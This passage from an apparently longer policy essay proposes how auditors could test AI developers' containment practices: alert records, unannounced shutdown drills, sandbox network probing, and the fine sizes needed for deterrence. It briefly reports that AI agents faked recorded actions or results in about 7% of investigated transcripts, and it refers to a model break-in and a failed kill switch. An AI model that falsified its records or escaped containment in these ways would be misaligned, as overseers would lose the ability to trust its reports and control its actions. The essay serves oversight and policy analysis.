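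Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas only a few developers build the most capable AI models and few organisations can audit them. Random assignment would still prevent a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor. But learning how a large AI company works takes time, so changing auditors every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated businesses, and three years might be a reasonable compromise.

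### An audit that could separate the views

An audit designed around the dispute would collect five kinds of evidence. The table shows what each view predicts.

| Evidence | Incentives weaken containment | Failures are honest mistakes | Useful tests need weaker containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of alerts and decisions to stop | Staff understood the danger and mentioned delay or lost work | Staff misread the alert or didn't know who could stop the test | Staff named a measurement that tighter containment would have ruined |
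| Time taken to stop | Longer close to a release or when stopping is expensive | Longer when the alert is hard to interpret | No link with release dates |
| Unannounced shutdown drills | Staff stop less often close to a release | Staff perform poorly at first and improve with practice | Staff stop promptly if the alarm concerns outsiders |
| Intended and actual network access | Known gaps stay open where closing them would slow work | Unknown gaps turn up anywhere, and staff close them quickly | Every open connection has a written reason |
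| Internal and public lists of incidents | The company mostly publishes what outsiders already know | Publication depends on severity, whoever knows | No clear prediction |

The records should include alerts that staff dismissed, and the auditor should choose which ones to examine, because a sample picked by the company could leave out every mistake. If staff wrongly let a test continue after 2% of alerts, an auditor would need a random sample of about 150 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. For each alert, the auditor would also need the messages written at the time, because people's memories change once they know the outcome. The company should keep copies of the records where its models can't reach them, because agents had faked some of the recorded actions or results in about 7% of the transcripts from the July investigation, mostly in obvious tests.

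With a complete list of alerts, the auditor could compare how long work continued after each one. Robinson's example of a training run that continued for two and a half hours after an alert would be more informative alongside a hundred others. The auditor should compare alerts of similar severity, because a slow response to a vague alarm is easier to forgive. The comparison should also account for how disruptive stopping would have been, since the internal-only model in the July break-in had no release date to delay.

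Even a careful comparison could be misleading. Staff may be slower before a release because they have more to do, or because the newest model behaves in ways they haven't seen before. Shutdown drills reduce this problem, because the auditor can send equally worrying alarms on randomly chosen days. Suppose staff ordered a stop in 18 of 20 drills far from a release but in only 10 of 20 close to one. A difference that large would happen by chance only about one time in 70. It still might not prove greed, since tired people also make worse decisions, but the notes on each drill would help to distinguish greed from tiredness.

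Forty real shutdowns would be expensive, so the auditor could end most drills as soon as someone gives the order to stop and let only a few continue to an actual shutdown. Those few would be worth the money, since OpenAI discovered in September that its kill switch didn't work. A senior person would have to know about each drill in advance, so that nobody called the police or Hugging Face about an imaginary attack.

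Checking network access is the closest equivalent at an AI company to measuring emissions at a factory chimney. An auditor can enter a sandbox, try to reach destinations that aren't on the approved list, and repeat the test later. The visits should be unannounced, because a company could otherwise secure the sandbox just for the day. Audits should also cover outside testing companies, since four developers were relying on Irregular when it left a connection open. For each gap, the auditor would need to know whether staff had already noticed it and what they would have had to give up to close it.

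The lists of incidents are probably the easiest evidence to interpret. Suppose a company had recorded 50 incidents of similar severity, 10 of which outsiders already knew about. If it had published nine of those 10 but only four of the other 40, the incentive view would look very strong. The auditor could report these totals without revealing anything confidential about the incidents. A company could keep its list short, so the auditor would have to search a sample of the raw records for incidents missing from the list.

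An audit that starts in 2028 won't explain what happened in 2026, and companies that expect an audit will behave better than they did before. Somebody should therefore examine the 2026 records separately, beginning with OpenAI's on-call notes from 27 June, its approval of the restart on 7 July, and the two employees' emails about monitoring. Investigators would learn more about OpenAI's motives from these few documents than from another thousand transcripts of its agents.

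### How large a fine would have to be

Audits can also change behaviour, as they did in Gujarat, if a bad result has consequences. In the earlier example of an alert during a test, the company gained $0.8 million on average by continuing when it should have stopped. A fine removes that gain if its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is at least $0.8 million. A $1 million fine works only if the company has at least an 80% chance of having to pay, while a $10 million fine requires a chance of at least 8%.

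If an auditor examined a random 20% of alerts and caught every violation among them, the detection rate would be 20%. The fine would then have to be at least $4 million. Even a repeat offender facing Illinois's highest fine, $3 million, would expect to pay only $0.6 million, less than it would gain by continuing. Those fines also don't punish continuing itself. They apply if, for instance, the company breaks its own framework or fails to report.

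Larger training runs need much larger penalties. In the earlier variant with $2 billion of possible harm, suppose that stopping would cost $20 million instead of $2 million. The company should still stop, because the expected harm is $40 million, but it would gain $18.8 million on average by carrying on. A $10 million fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. A $100 million fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least about 19%.

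A large fine for every decision to continue could make companies stop tests they ought to finish. If the chance of harm in the original example were 0.5% instead of 2%, the expected harm would be $1 million and stopping would cost $2 million, so continuing would be right. But a $10 million fine with a 20% chance of detection would cost the company $2 million on average, more than the $1.7 million it would gain by continuing. Legislators could avoid this by fining companies only for continuing without a proper check, for example if nobody had established within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

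Publicity may deter companies more than fines of the present size. If a published finding that a company had ignored an alert would cost it $4 million in business, a 20% chance of that finding would cancel the $0.8 million gain. In Illinois, this deterrent depends partly on what the company redacts, because it prepares the public copy of its own audit.
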